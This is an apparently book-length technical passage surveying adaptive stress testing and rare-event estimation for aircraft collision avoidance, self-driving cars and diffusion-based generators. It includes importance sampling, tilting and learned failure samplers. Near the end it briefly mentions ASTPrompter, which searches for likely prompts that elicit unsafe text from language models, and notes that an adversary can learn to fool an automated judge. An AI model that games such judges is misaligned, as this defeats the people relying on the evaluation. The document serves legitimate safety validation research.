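Adaptive stress testing produces a single simulator run containing the most likely sequence of disturbances that makes the system under test fail. An engineer can replay the run to see what went wrong. The cross-entropy method and neural bridge sampling instead estimate a probability.

The search favours likely disturbances because almost any system will fail if its surroundings behave badly enough. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) that an oncoming car can swerve into our lane too late for us to avoid it. We learn little about how good the driver is from simulating such a crash.

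### The search as a Markov decision process

A *Markov decision process* is a mathematical description of repeated choices. At each step, an agent observes a state and picks an action. It then receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much total reward as it can.

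In adaptive stress testing, the learning program is an adversary. Its state is that of the whole simulation, including the system under test. Its actions are disturbances, such as a gust of wind, a pilot's turn, a pedestrian's change of pace or a sensor error. After each step, the simulator returns the likelihood of the disturbance and whether a failure occurred. It may also return a *miss distance* d, which measures how close the run came to failure.

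Write s₀, s₁ and so on for the states and x₀, x₁ and so on for the disturbances. Among all sequences that end in failure, the adversary looks for the one with the largest value of

p(x₀ | s₀) · p(x₁ | s₁) · … · p(x_T | s_T)

Lee and colleagues turned this aim into a reward with three terms:

- While the run continues, each step earns ln p(x | s), the logarithm of the disturbance's likelihood.
- A run that ends in failure earns a fixed bonus, R.
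- A run that ends without a failure earns −d, so a near miss costs less than a wide one.

Adding logarithms has the same effect as multiplying probabilities. A turn with a probability of 1 in 100 gives a reward of −4.6, and a climb with a probability of 1 in 1,000 gives −6.9. Their sum, −11.5, is the logarithm of 1 in 100,000.

The bonus must outweigh the penalty for unlikely disturbances. Suppose an uneventful run earns −5 from its disturbances and the most likely failure earns −40. The bonus plus the miss distance must then exceed 35, or the adversary will learn to choose likely disturbances that cause no failure. The bonus doesn't depend on severity, so a graze earns as much as a head-on collision. Unlike the reward that trained the adversarial traffic in the previous section, this one also contains no importance weights, so the search does not produce a failure rate.

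### Tree search and neural networks

Lee and colleagues tested a compiled program whose internal state they could not see. They therefore had the adversary choose *seeds*, the numbers that start a random number generator, instead of choosing disturbances directly. The same seeds always reproduce the same run, so the adversary can return to any earlier moment by replaying the seeds that led there.

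To choose the seeds they used Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. It builds a tree of partial runs, and each new run goes through these steps:

1. Start at the root of the tree. At each point, either try a new random seed or reuse an old one. The number of seeds allowed at a point grows with the number of visits to it.
2. When reusing a seed, pick the one with the highest value of Q + c√(ln N / n). Q is the average reward that followed this seed, N is the number of visits to the point, and n is the number of times the search has tried the seed. The second part of the formula favours seeds that have had few trials.
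3. On reaching a point that is not yet in the tree, add it and finish the run with random seeds.
4. Use the total reward to update the averages along the path, and keep the best complete run so far.

With the settings in the aircraft study, the search tries about 320 different seeds for the first second of flight over 2,000 runs. The tree therefore covers only the early part of most encounters, and random seeds determine the rest. Tree search approaches the best path as the number of runs grows without limit, but after 2,000 runs "the most likely failure" is only the most likely one found so far.

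The search also can't generalise from one seed to another, because seeds 17 and 18 may produce entirely different disturbances. Deep reinforcement learning avoids this problem by training a neural network to choose the disturbances directly. The network learns from batches of runs, and what it learns in one state carries over to similar states. If the simulator hides part of its state, the network can use a memory of earlier observations. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) used such a network to steer several ships towards one with an automatic collision-avoidance system, in a simulator built from black-box components.

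### Near misses between aircraft

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb, descend or hold their course. In September 2018 the aviation standards body RTCA accepted it as the successor to TCAS. In the tests, a failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

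The disturbances were the pilots' own commands to turn, climb or change speed. The likelihoods of these commands came from a statistical model of radar recordings of US airspace. The simulated pilots obeyed the first instruction from ACAS X after five seconds and later ones after three.

The researchers ran 100 searches with two aircraft, each from a different starting position and with 2,000 runs, and 18 found a near collision. With three aircraft and 1,000 runs per search, 25 out of 100 did. Ordinary sampling found none in the two-aircraft encounters in the same computing time.

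The 18% is the share of searches in which at least one of 2,000 steered runs ended in a near collision. It is not a collision rate, because the researchers also picked starting positions that were likely to bring the aircraft together. The other 82 searches are hard to interpret, because a near collision may have been impossible from those positions or the search may have missed it.

In one failure, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five-second delay, so the pilot who had been told to climb started climbing from below the other aircraft. Other failures depended on sudden, violent manoeuvres towards another aircraft. Lee and colleagues think these are even rarer than their model predicts, because ACAS X alerts pilots to nearby traffic before it gives instructions, and the simulator left out those alerts. An error in the disturbance model therefore changes which failure counts as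 most likely.

The three-aircraft searches exposed a weakness in the design of ACAS X. The system coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases each of the three received contradictory messages from the other two. All three then got the same instruction and stayed at similar heights as they approached each other. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it.

When a new system replaces an old one, engineers also want to know where the new one does worse. *Differential* adaptive stress testing runs the two systems in separate copies of the simulator with the same seeds. The adversary receives the bonus if the new system fails and loses the same amount if the old one does. Its reward also increases when the miss distance is small for the new system and large for the old one, and it includes the likelihoods of both runs.

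Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 starting positions in each direction and kept the ten best paths from each. They found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only TCAS failed. This agrees with large random samples, in which ACAS X had between 17% and 54% fewer near collisions. However, the 28 paths came from only 10 starting positions and the 39 from 22. Paths from the same position tend to resemble each other, so these 67 paths are much weaker evidence than 67 independent ones would be.

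### A pedestrian at a crossing

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour. At each step, the adversary sets six numbers for each pedestrian: the acceleration, the error in the car's measurement of position, and the error in its measurement of velocity, each in two directions. The car brakes for pedestrians on the road but ignores anyone still on the kerb.

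The researchers compared tree search with a neural network in three scenarios. The table gives the average number of simulator steps for one tree search, the number of steps for the network, and the score of the best path. A score closer to zero means a more likely path.

| Scenario | Steps, tree search | Steps, network | Score, tree search | Score, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m from the lane's centre | 4.9 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 |
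| One pedestrian, 4 m from the lane's centre | 18,500 | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 16 million | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

Koren and colleagues multiplied the tree-search figures by 100, the number of searches they thought necessary for a reliable result, and concluded that the network needs less than 1% as many steps as tree search. Without the multiplication, tree search takes 6 and 16 times as many steps as the network in two scenarios, but the network takes 43 times as many in the third. The evidence that the network finds likelier paths is stronger. Much of the gap in scores comes from small sensor errors that tree search failed to remove, but the network still scores higher in all three scenarios when these errors are set to zero.

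The scores are only a rough guide to likelihood. Each disturbance carries a penalty of ln(1 + M), where M is its distance from the average disturbance, measured in standard deviations. Two disturbances with M = 1 therefore carry the same total penalty as one with M = 3 followed by one with M = 0. Under the normal distribution the researchers assumed, the two mild disturbances are about 33 times as likely, so the reward penalizes a few violent movements too little. Koren and colleagues also chose the spread of the pedestrians' movements by hand, so paths that are likely under their model may not be likely for a real pedestrian.

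In the second scenario, the crash revealed a fault in the car, which should have monitored the kerb. In the other two, the pedestrian turned towards the car and was to blame, so the designers learned nothing they could use.

### Repeated and unavoidable crashes

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) had the same difficulty in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, using a scenario with two cars and two pedestrians. They searched for 25 failures, and all 25 they found were of the same type, in which the front car stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian came too close to the car.

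To get more variety, they replaced the fixed bonus with one that grows with the average distance between the new path and the failures already found. With the same number of runs, the search returned 15 failures caused by pedestrians, 4 in which the front car braked too little, and 6 in which the rear car came too close to the front one. The last two types point to real faults. However, rewarding novelty leads the adversary to use less likely disturbances, so the search no longer returns the most likely failures.

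To exclude unavoidable crashes, Corso and colleagues used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, formal driving rules about safe distances and proper braking. A crash counted as a failure only if the car had broken these rules for more than a set share of the run. They trained one adversary with the original reward and another with the new one, then sampled 1,000 runs from each. The car had broken no rule in most of the crashes found with the original reward. With the new reward, it had broken a rule in every crash, and in most of them for over a quarter of the run.

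Rules of this kind assess the car's conduct but don't directly establish whether better conduct would have prevented the crash. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, check this by replaying each crash. Their system, CARS, keeps the attacking vehicle's movements fixed and replaces the tested car's driver with a model of a "careful and competent" driver, a standard from a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping. If the model driver avoids the crash, CARS classifies the tested car as responsible.

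At each step, CARS picks as the attacker the nearby vehicle best placed to threaten the tested car. A diffusion model trained on recorded traffic generates the attacker's movements, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the model to produce more crashes.

In city traffic, the careful-driver model avoided 88.7% of the crashes that CARS produced, compared with 44.8% of those from the best of three other crash generators. Two alternative models of good driving avoided 79.7% and 97.1% of the CARS crashes. Of these crashes, 73.8% were avoided by all three models, and 2.2% by none. On German roundabouts, where CARS had no training, the careful-driver model avoided only 57.5% of the crashes it produced.

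The replay can misjudge in either direction whether a crash was avoidable. The attacker doesn't react when the careful driver brakes, which makes some crashes look easier to avoid than they were. The careful driver can only brake, so a crash that a small swerve would have prevented may count as unavoidable. CARS rewards the attacker for approaching and hitting the tested car, but the reward has no term for likelihood. The traffic model keeps the attacker's movements plausible, but the resulting crash may still be extremely rare.

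### Hints and detailed simulators

An engineer has to design the miss distance, which guides the adversary towards failures. Without it, the adversary gets no sign of progress until it happens to find a failure. Meanwhile, the likelihood term steers it towards ordinary disturbances, which seldom cause a good system to fail.

Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, removed the hint from the pedestrian problem. Go-Explore is an algorithm designed for video games in which rewards are rare. It stores moments from earlier runs, returns to one of them by replaying the actions that led to it, and explores at random from there. In a run of 50 steps, Go-Explore and tree search both found a crash, but a neural network did not. When they divided the same run into 100 shorter steps, only Go-Explore found one.

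Go-Explore did not do best in every test. In an easier scenario with the hint, the network found a more likely crash than the other two methods did, and tree search beat Go-Explore in the 50-step run. Go-Explore seems most useful for finding a first failure, and another method can then search for a more likely version of it.

Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) used one such method, the *backward algorithm*, in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing and the Backward Algorithm* to reduce the computation needed with detailed simulators. They found a crash in a faster, less detailed simulator. They then started the detailed simulator a few steps before the end of that crash, trained the adversary until it caused a failure from there, and repeated the process from progressively earlier points. If five successive starting points produced no failure, they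 rejected the crash as a product of the faster simulator's errors.

| What the cheap simulator simplified | Detailed steps, direct search | Detailed steps, backward algorithm | Cheap steps beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time (steps five times as long) | 44,800 | 19,760 | 25,600 |
| Positions and speeds (rounded) | 46,800 | 13,320 | 57,200 |
| Tracking of the pedestrian (switched off) | 44,800 | 18,600 | 112,000 |
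| Lidar perception (replaced by simple noise) | 135,000 | 6,330 | 100,000 |

In three of the four cases, the total number of steps went up. The method therefore saves time only if the simpler simulator is much faster. This was the case with DriveSim, a detailed commercial simulator from Nvidia. After 265,450 steps in the simpler simulator, the researchers found a crash in 4,060 DriveSim steps, which took ten hours. At that speed, the first 265,450 steps would have taken 27 days in DriveSim.

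The search has no starting point for a failure that exists only in the detailed simulator. Koren and colleagues accept this limitation because they want to find a likely and instructive failure, not to estimate the total failure probability. They warn that the resulting bias could badly distort such an estimate.

### The most likely path and the most probable kind of failure

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) argue in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that the most likely failure bounds the likelihood of failures, since no other failure is more likely. The bound holds for any single path, but not for the system's overall chance of failing.

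Suppose a self-driving car can fail in two ways. It crashes if low sun blinds its camera at a particular moment, which can happen along only one path. It also crashes if a cyclist comes out from behind a parked van, which can happen along 10,000 paths that differ in the cyclist's speed and timing.

| Kind of failure | Number of paths | Probability of each path | Total probability |
|---|---|---|---|
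| Blinded camera | 1 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Hidden cyclist | 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 |

A perfect search for the most likely failure path returns the blinded camera, which is 100 times as likely as any single cyclist crash. But the cyclist crashes together are 100 times as likely as the blinded camera, so fixing the camera removes about 1% of the failures.

A random audit would give the opposite impression. In 30,000 ordinary runs, an auditor has a 95% chance of seeing at least one cyclist crash and a 3% chance of seeing the camera fail. If the search returned its ten best paths instead of one, the list would contain the camera failure and nine cyclist crashes. The engineer would then know about both kinds of failure, but could easily conclude from the list that the cyclist is the smaller problem.

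The probability of the most likely failing path, 1 in a million, is a lower bound on the total probability of failure. Multiplying it by the number of failing paths gives an upper bound of 1%, about 100 times the true total. In a real simulator, nobody knows how many paths fail. Using the number of all paths instead makes the bound worthless, because 50 steps with ten possible disturbances at each give 10⁵⁰ paths.

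When disturbances vary continuously, there is no longer even a lower bound, because any exact flight path has probability zero and the simulator returns a probability density instead. Lee and colleagues report densities between about 10⁻¹⁹ and 10⁻⁴ for their near collisions, but these numbers depend on the units. Measuring one aircraft's turns in radians instead of degrees multiplies the density by 57 at every step, or by about 10⁷⁰ over 40 steps. This doesn't affect how flights of equal length rank against each other, but it can change the ranking of flights of different lengths.

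Estimating how often failures occur with a learned adversary requires restoring the importance weights. *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) uses the adversary as a proposal distribution. At each step, the disturbance is drawn either from its natural distribution or from a copy of that distribution centred on the adversary's choice. On a simple runway problem with a known failure probability of 4.0 × 10⁻¹³, ten million weighted samples gave an estimate of 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, with a standard error of 1.4 × 10⁻¹³. Ordinary sampling would need more than ten trillion runs for the same precision.

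If the adversary has learned to cause only one kind of failure, the weighted estimate will usually miss the others, as happened with the cross-entropy method. In the example, an adversary trained on the blinded camera would probably give an estimate near 1 in a million. *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to guide a Markov chain, a random walk that in the long run visits failures in proportion to their probability. If such a walk explored the example fully, 99 out of 100 failures it visited would involve the cyclist.

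### What a world generator would need

To run adaptive stress testing on a world generator, a searcher would first have to decide what counts as a disturbance. One option is the random numbers behind each frame. Tree search over seeds suits this well because it needs no access to the generator's internal state. However, the generator must accept seeds and reproduce the same world from them, and users of Genie 4 can't set the random numbers. The search is also slow. One search of 2,000 two-minute sessions takes 67 hours, and 100 searches like those in the aircraft study would take about nine months on a single machine.

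The searcher could instead disturb the images directly, as *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) does with the inputs to a neural network controller. But the generator might never produce the altered images, so a separate model would have to estimate their likelihood.

The likelihood of the random numbers is known, but it is a poor guide to which draws are typical. The density of independent standard normal numbers is highest where all of them are zero. With 10,000 numbers, a typical draw is about 100 units from that point, and its density is lower by a factor of roughly e⁵⁰⁰⁰. An adversary rewarded for likelihood would push the numbers towards zero and produce worlds that ordinary users never get.

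If the disturbances are instructions that the user types, estimating their likelihood requires a model of what people write. *ASTPrompter* (2024) takes a similar approach to language models, with likely text as the disturbance and unsafe text as the failure. It measures likelihood by how well a language model predicts the text. This helps exclude gibberish, but a predictable sentence may still be one that few users would type.

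The last thing to define is the event. It could be an agent's failure in the generated world, or the appearance of a stated kind of world whatever the agent does. It could also be a prediction error by the generator, as in *Where World Models Break* (2026). A driving simulator keeps exact positions, so a program can detect a collision and calculate the miss distance. A world generator may supply only pictures and sound, so a judge would have to detect the event and score how close each miss came. For example, it would have to score how close an ordinary garden came to containing a ghost, and it would sometimes accept a garden that has none. Because the adversary's bonus depends on the judge's verdict, the adversary will also learn to produce gardens that are wrongly accepted if they are easier to reach than real ghosts.

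## Searching the random inputs of diffusion models

Diffusion models such as Genie 2 start from independent standard normal random numbers and remove the noise in steps, often hundreds. At each step, a neural network estimates the clean picture, video or vehicle path from the noisy one. It learns to do this from real examples with added noise. Some samplers also add a little fresh noise after each step.

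Drawing an output from a diffusion model is easy, but calculating the output's probability density is hard. If the sampler adds fresh noise as it runs, many noise sequences lead to the same output, and its density is an integral over all of them. If all the noise comes at the start, we have to calculate how much each step stretches or squeezes the space around the output, because stretching lowers the density by spreading the same probability over a larger volume.

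Manshausen, Brenowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards accurate extreme event likelihoods from diffusion model climate emulators*, did this calculation for a model of the atmosphere that they had steered towards tropical cyclones over Miami. Strong steering made the importance weights erratic, so they reduced it to a tenth. At the strictest detection threshold, the set of steered samples then contained 38 cyclones, compared with 6 in a set of ordinary samples of the same size. The two sets gave consistent estimates of how often the cyclones occur. However, generating a steered sample and computing its weight took 33 times as long as generating an ordinary sample, and they estimated that 2.25 times as many ordinary samples would have given the same gain in precision.

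The density is also a poor measure of how extreme an output is. In March 2022, temperatures in part of Antarctica rose 39°C above normal, but a smaller model trained by Manshausen and colleagues assigned that heatwave a density typical of the season.

### Weighting the noise instead

An auditor usually wants the probability of an event and has no use for the density of a single world. With the prompt c fixed, every event in the output is also an event in the noise z, namely the set of noise vectors that lead to it, so

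p = ∫ h(g(c, z)) φ(z) dz

Here φ is the standard normal density, and h is 1 if the judge accepts the world and 0 if not. If the searcher draws z from a proposal q, the importance weight is φ(z)/q(z). Both densities have known formulas, so the searcher can compute the weight exactly. The network affects only h, which the searcher finds by generating the world and showing it to the judge.

The simplest proposal moves the centre of the noise from zero to some vector m and leaves its spread alone. The weight is then

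w(z) = e^(|m|²/2 − m·z)

where |m| is the length of m, and m·z is the sum of the products of their coordinates. The lecture notes *Variance Reduction Methods II* use the one-dimensional version to estimate the probability that a standard normal number exceeds 20. A million draws centred at 20 gave 2.75 × 10⁻⁸⁹, with a standard error of about half a percent.

Engineers who estimate the reliability of structures and machines often convert their random variables to standard normal ones before they search. *Gradient-free Importance Sampling Scheme for Efficient Reliability Estimation* (2025) describes this conversion as often uncomplicated. A diffusion model doesn't need it because its random inputs are already normal.

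To steer and replay worlds freely, the searcher must control every random input, including the noise added at later steps and frames and the random choices of any agent in the world. With partial control, the weights can still be correct if the remaining inputs keep their usual distribution, because their densities cancel in the ratio. But the same steered noise may then produce a tail world in one run and an ordinary world in the next, and no proposal can remove the variance this causes.

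The method fails in several cases. If the searcher saves time by using fewer denoising steps than users get, the function g changes and the estimate describes a different generator. If a service accepts only seeds, the searcher can replay a run but can't make the service use noise centred at m. Noise found by optimisation has no proposal density, so it has no weight. For example, *StressDream* (2026) steers video models of driving and robot manipulation by gradient ascent on the initial noise, repeatedly changing the noise in the direction that most increases a score. This can uncover a bad outcome for a robot to avoid, but it can't be used to estimate how often that outcome would occur.

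### The price of a poor direction

The noise in *StressDream* has about a million dimensions for driving and 50,000 for manipulation. Most of those directions are probably irrelevant to any particular event, and moving the proposal along them takes a lot of compute.

Suppose the noise has many coordinates, and the event is that the first one exceeds 4. A proposal that moves the centre by 4 in that coordinate needs about 450 draws for a relative error of 10%, as before. Suppose the searcher has also moved the centre by a distance of 2 in directions that don't affect the event. Half of the draws are still hits, but each weight is multiplied by an extra random factor. This factor averages 1, so the estimate stays unbiased, but its square averages e^(2²) = e⁴, or about 55.

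The second moment of the weighted hits, the average of h(x)w(x)², therefore rises from 5.5p² to about 301p². Subtracting p² leaves a variance of 300p² per draw, so a relative error of 10% now takes 30,000 draws. With two-minute sessions, that means six weeks of work instead of fifteen hours. If the irrelevant shift has a length of 3, the search needs 4.5 million draws, more than the 3.2 million a random audit needs.

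Shifts of this size easily arise by accident. In the cross-entropy method, the searcher sets the new centre to the average of the runs that came closest to the event. The true average of an irrelevant coordinate is zero, but the average over n runs is off by about 1/√n. With d irrelevant coordinates, the resulting shift has a squared length of about d/n. For 10,000 coordinates and 100 runs, this is 100, and the second moment grows by a factor of e¹⁰⁰. Keeping the shift to a length of 2 requires 2,500 runs, or 250,000 if the noise has a million coordinates. If the runs are weighted unequally, even more are needed.

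A searcher can avoid the problem by finding a good direction some other way. *Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events* (2026) builds its proposal around the *instanton*, the most likely point in the rare region. For normal noise this is the point closest to zero, which in the example is 4 in the first coordinate and zero in all others. The instanton is only the centre of the proposal, and the draws around it keep their normal randomness in every other direction. Without that randomness, every irrelevant number would be zero, which would give worlds that users never see, as described in the previous section.

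### Steering every denoising step

A fixed shift is chosen before denoising begins and can't be adjusted later. DireSMC, the method in *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues, 2026), chooses a new shift at each denoising step. It predicts the finished output from the partly denoised one, then shifts the next step in the direction that brings the prediction closer to the event. In the kind of sampler it uses, each step is a calculated mean plus fresh normal noise. Steering changes the mean but not the spread, so the weight for each step is the one given above for a shifted normal. The weights of all the steps are multiplied together.

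DireSMC runs a population of outputs together. When a few of them hold most of the total weight, it copies outputs in proportion to their weights, as neural bridge sampling does. The estimate of p is unbiased even if the steering is bad, but bad steering increases its variance.

Subedi and colleagues tested this on a diffusion model that produces monthly weather maps. The event was an unusually hot and dry July in the part of North America that had a severe heatwave in 2021. They compared 16 runs of 1,024 maps each against about ten million ordinary maps.

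| Probability in ordinary maps | Average estimate divided by this probability | Relative scatter of one run | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 in 1,000 | 0.97 | 7% | 9 times |
| 2.1 in 10,000 | 0.99 | 11% | 47 times |
| 1.4 in 100,000 | 1.04 | 8% | 1,413 times |

The speed-ups account for the extra computation in steering, since by these figures a steered map takes seven or eight times as much computation as an unsteered one. They don't include the trial runs used to choose the settings. With only 16 runs, the scatter is uncertain by nearly a fifth, so each speed-up could easily be off by a third. The gain for the rarest event is large enough to remain after allowing for both the trial runs and this uncertainty.

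The estimates describe the model as sampled, in this case with 200 denoising steps, and the probabilities would change slightly with more steps. A climate scientist would count this difference as an error, but someone auditing a world generator wants to measure the model as sampled, provided that the audit uses the same number of steps as the public service. The score is a greater obstacle, because an event such as a ghost appearing in a garden lacks the obvious thresholds and gradients of temperature and humidity.

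### Exponential tilting and DiffTilt

*Exponential tilting* changes a distribution by multiplying its density by an exponential function of a score S:

p_β(x) = f(x) · e^(βS(x)) / Z(β)

The number β sets the strength of the tilt. Dividing by Z(β), the average of e^(βS(x)) under the base distribution, makes the total probability 1. If f is the standard normal density and the score is x itself, the tilt moves the centre to β, so the earlier proposal centred at 4 is a tilt with β = 4. The intermediate distributions in neural bridge sampling are also tilts. Of all distributions with a given average score, the tilted one is closest to the base distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

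Tilting multiplies the odds of failure by the ratio of the average e^(βS) among failures to the average among non-failures. If failures occur once in 100,000 runs and this ratio is 1,000, tilting makes them occur about once in 100 runs. If the score tends to be higher for safe runs, tilting makes failures rarer.

Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)*, use this idea to look for failures of vehicles and control systems. Their diffusion model generates test inputs, and a conventional simulator then runs them. The search has these steps:

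1. Before the search, train the diffusion model on 500 or 4,000 pairs. Each pair consists of an input, such as a driver's use of throttle and brake over time, and a record of how the system responded.
2. Generate 4, 8 or 16 inputs without steering and run them in the simulator.
3. Train a neural network on the results so far to predict how close a pair is to failure. Its prediction is the score S.
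4. Generate a batch of candidate pairs. At each denoising step, estimate the finished pair and shift the step in the direction in which S rises fastest.
5. Choose one candidate at random, with probability proportional to e^(βS), and run its input in the simulator.
6. Stop if the system fails. Otherwise, add the result to the data and return to step 3.

The simulator runs once per round, for up to 30 rounds in two of the three test systems and up to 200 in the third. The simulator receives only the input and computes the response itself, so errors in the diffusion model can't produce a false failure.

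The systems were an automatic transmission, a line of five cars following one another, and a truck with a trailer. The truck's requirement was that it never reaches its goal, so finding a failure meant finding a way to drive it there. The baseline was FReaK, a leading search method that builds a linear approximation of the system and optimises the input within it. The table gives some of the results, with DiffTilt trained on 4,000 pairs and starting from 16 inputs. The number of simulator runs is an average over successful searches.

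| Test | FReaK, successes in 10 | FReaK, simulator runs | DiffTilt, successes in 10 | DiffTilt, simulator runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission: engine speed limit | 10 | 2.1 | 10 | 10.6 |
| Transmission: road speed limit | 10 | 4.8 | 0 | – |
| Five cars: all gaps above 7.5 units | 10 | 110.5 | 10 | 18.1 |
| Five cars: last gap regularly above 8 units for 5 seconds | 10 | 176.7 | 3 | 25.3 |
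| Truck: open space, strict tolerances | 1 | 133 | 10 | 30.9 |
| Truck: scattered obstacles | 1 | 110 | 10 | 44.9 |
| Truck: wide parking space | 10 | 26.8 | 10 | 56.3 |

DiffTilt did worse than FReaK on the transmission. FReaK found a failure of each of the ten requirements in every search, while DiffTilt never found one for three of them. Two of those three concern how long the transmission stays in a gear. Because gears change in jumps, many different inputs get the same score, so the gradient doesn't show how to change the input. DiffTilt did best with the truck, but part of its advantage there came from using a running measure of progress towards the goal. FReaK requires a logical formula, and the only one it had stated that the truck never arrives.

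In the fourth row, averaging only over successful searches makes DiffTilt look more efficient than it was. Seven of its ten searches each used all 46 simulator runs and found nothing. With those runs included, it needed about 133 runs per failure, not far below FReaK's 177. DiffTilt also needs training pairs. FReaK found a failure of each of the six requirements for the five cars in about 350 simulator runs altogether, less than a tenth of the 4,000 pairs that DiffTilt learned from. Khandait and colleagues reuse the trained model for every requirement on the same system, so the training could be worthwhile when there are many requirements. With only 500 pairs, DiffTilt never succeeded in the truck tests with strict tolerances or scattered obstacles.

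DiffTilt finds failures but doesn't estimate their probability. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* calls this kind of search falsification. Khandait and colleagues show that tilting is mathematically a form of importance sampling, but they don't compute weights. Adding weights would be difficult because the search tilts the candidates once while generating them and again while choosing among them, and the score changes after every run.

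### Learning to sample the failures

A diffusion model can also learn to produce failures in their natural proportions. Its target is then the ideal proposal of importance sampling.

*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) trains such a model in rounds. In each round, the model generates disturbances for a requested distance from failure, and the simulator measures the distance they actually reach. The model then trains on the most dangerous disturbances collected so far, and the requested distances shrink in the next round. This resembles the cross-entropy method, but a diffusion model can represent far more complicated distributions than a normal distribution can.

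In one test, a simulated lunar lander with noisy sensors missed its landing pad about once in 1.8 million ordinary runs. After 100,000 training runs, 67% of the disturbances from the diffusion model made it miss. Adaptive stress testing did better by this measure, with 91%, while the cross-entropy method produced no failures.

Delecki and colleagues also measured *coverage*, the share of real failures that have a generated failure close by. Collecting the real failures by ordinary sampling took two billion runs. Coverage was 88% for the diffusion model and 3% for adaptive stress testing, which had learned to cause nearly the same failure every time. For an automatic system that keeps an F-16 fighter from hitting the ground, with 1,200 random numbers per run, coverage was 98% for the diffusion model and 0.2% for adaptive stress testing.

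*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to varying starting conditions. A self-driving car approaches a four-way intersection from the south, and another car arrives from one of the four roads. At each of 23 moments, the self-driving car measures the other car's position and velocity with some error. The diffusion model takes the starting positions and speeds and generates the 92 measurement errors of a run that may end in a collision. Wang and colleagues trained one model for each road, which took between 16 and 90 hours on a single graphics processor.

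The researchers first ran 771 million ordinary simulations over three weeks to learn what real failures look like. The table compares the diffusion models with the cross-entropy method.

| Other car's road | Collisions per million ordinary runs | Colliding share, diffusion | Colliding share, cross-entropy | Coverage, diffusion | Coverage, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1.45 | 21.3% | 0% | 80% | – |
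| West | 21.7 | 0.94% | 0.69% | 43% | 24% |
| East | 92.5 | 1.60% | 1.38% | 78% | 38% |
| North | 757 | 0.48% | 1.30% | 90% | 48% |

The diffusion model made collisions about 147,000 times as common for the south road but only six times as common for the north road. Its coverage was better than the cross-entropy method's wherever both found collisions, but it still missed more than half of the variety for the west road. Discovering this gap required 50 million ordinary runs for comparison.

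Learned samplers can be used for planning as well as testing. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) compresses them into faster models for a planner that tries to avoid collisions.

### Relative frequency without a failure rate

A perfect sampler would learn the ideal proposal, in which a failure x has density f(x)/p, where p is the overall failure rate. Since p is the same for every failure, it cancels when we compare how common two kinds of failure are. If one kind makes up 75% of the sample and another 25%, the first is three times as common in ordinary use. But the sample contains no information about p. Suppose one car hits a turning vehicle in 3 of every million runs and a crossing vehicle in 1 of every million, while for a second car the rates are 3 and 1 in every thousand. If the two cars' collisions look alike, perfect samplers will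 produce the same distribution of failures for both, even though the second car crashes 1,000 times as often.

The share of generated runs that end in a collision doesn't measure how likely a collision is, because it depends on how well the sampler has learned. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, collisions with a car from the north were 522 times as common as collisions with one from the south. Yet the sampler for the south produced collisions 44 times as often as the sampler for the north.

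Even relative frequencies are valid only within the cases a single sampler covers, so an engineer can't use the four models to compare the four roads. The same problem affects starting conditions. If the engineer draws starting conditions as they ordinarily occur and samples one collision from each, a start that almost never leads to a collision counts as much as one that often does. To correct this, the engineer would need the failure rate for each start.

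Importance weights could supply p, but they require the sampler's density. As noted at the start of this section, that density is hard to compute for a diffusion model.

Normalizing flows, the invertible networks used in neural bridge sampling, give the density of everything they generate. *Rare Event Probability Learning by Normalizing Flows* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trains a flow on a series of events, each contained in the one before, and uses the last version of the flow as the proposal for a weighted estimate. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) combines several flows and, during training, also draws some samples from a broad, heavy-tailed distribution. Those samples may land in a failure region that the flows have missed, which the flows can then learn to cover before the final estimate.

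## Estimating rare outputs of language models

A language model generates text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws one. Multiplying the probabilities of the drawn tokens gives the probability of the whole text, a quantity that is hard to compute for a diffusion model. Many world generators also build their outputs step by step, so language models are the best available test of whether anyone can estimate how often a learned generator produces rare outputs.

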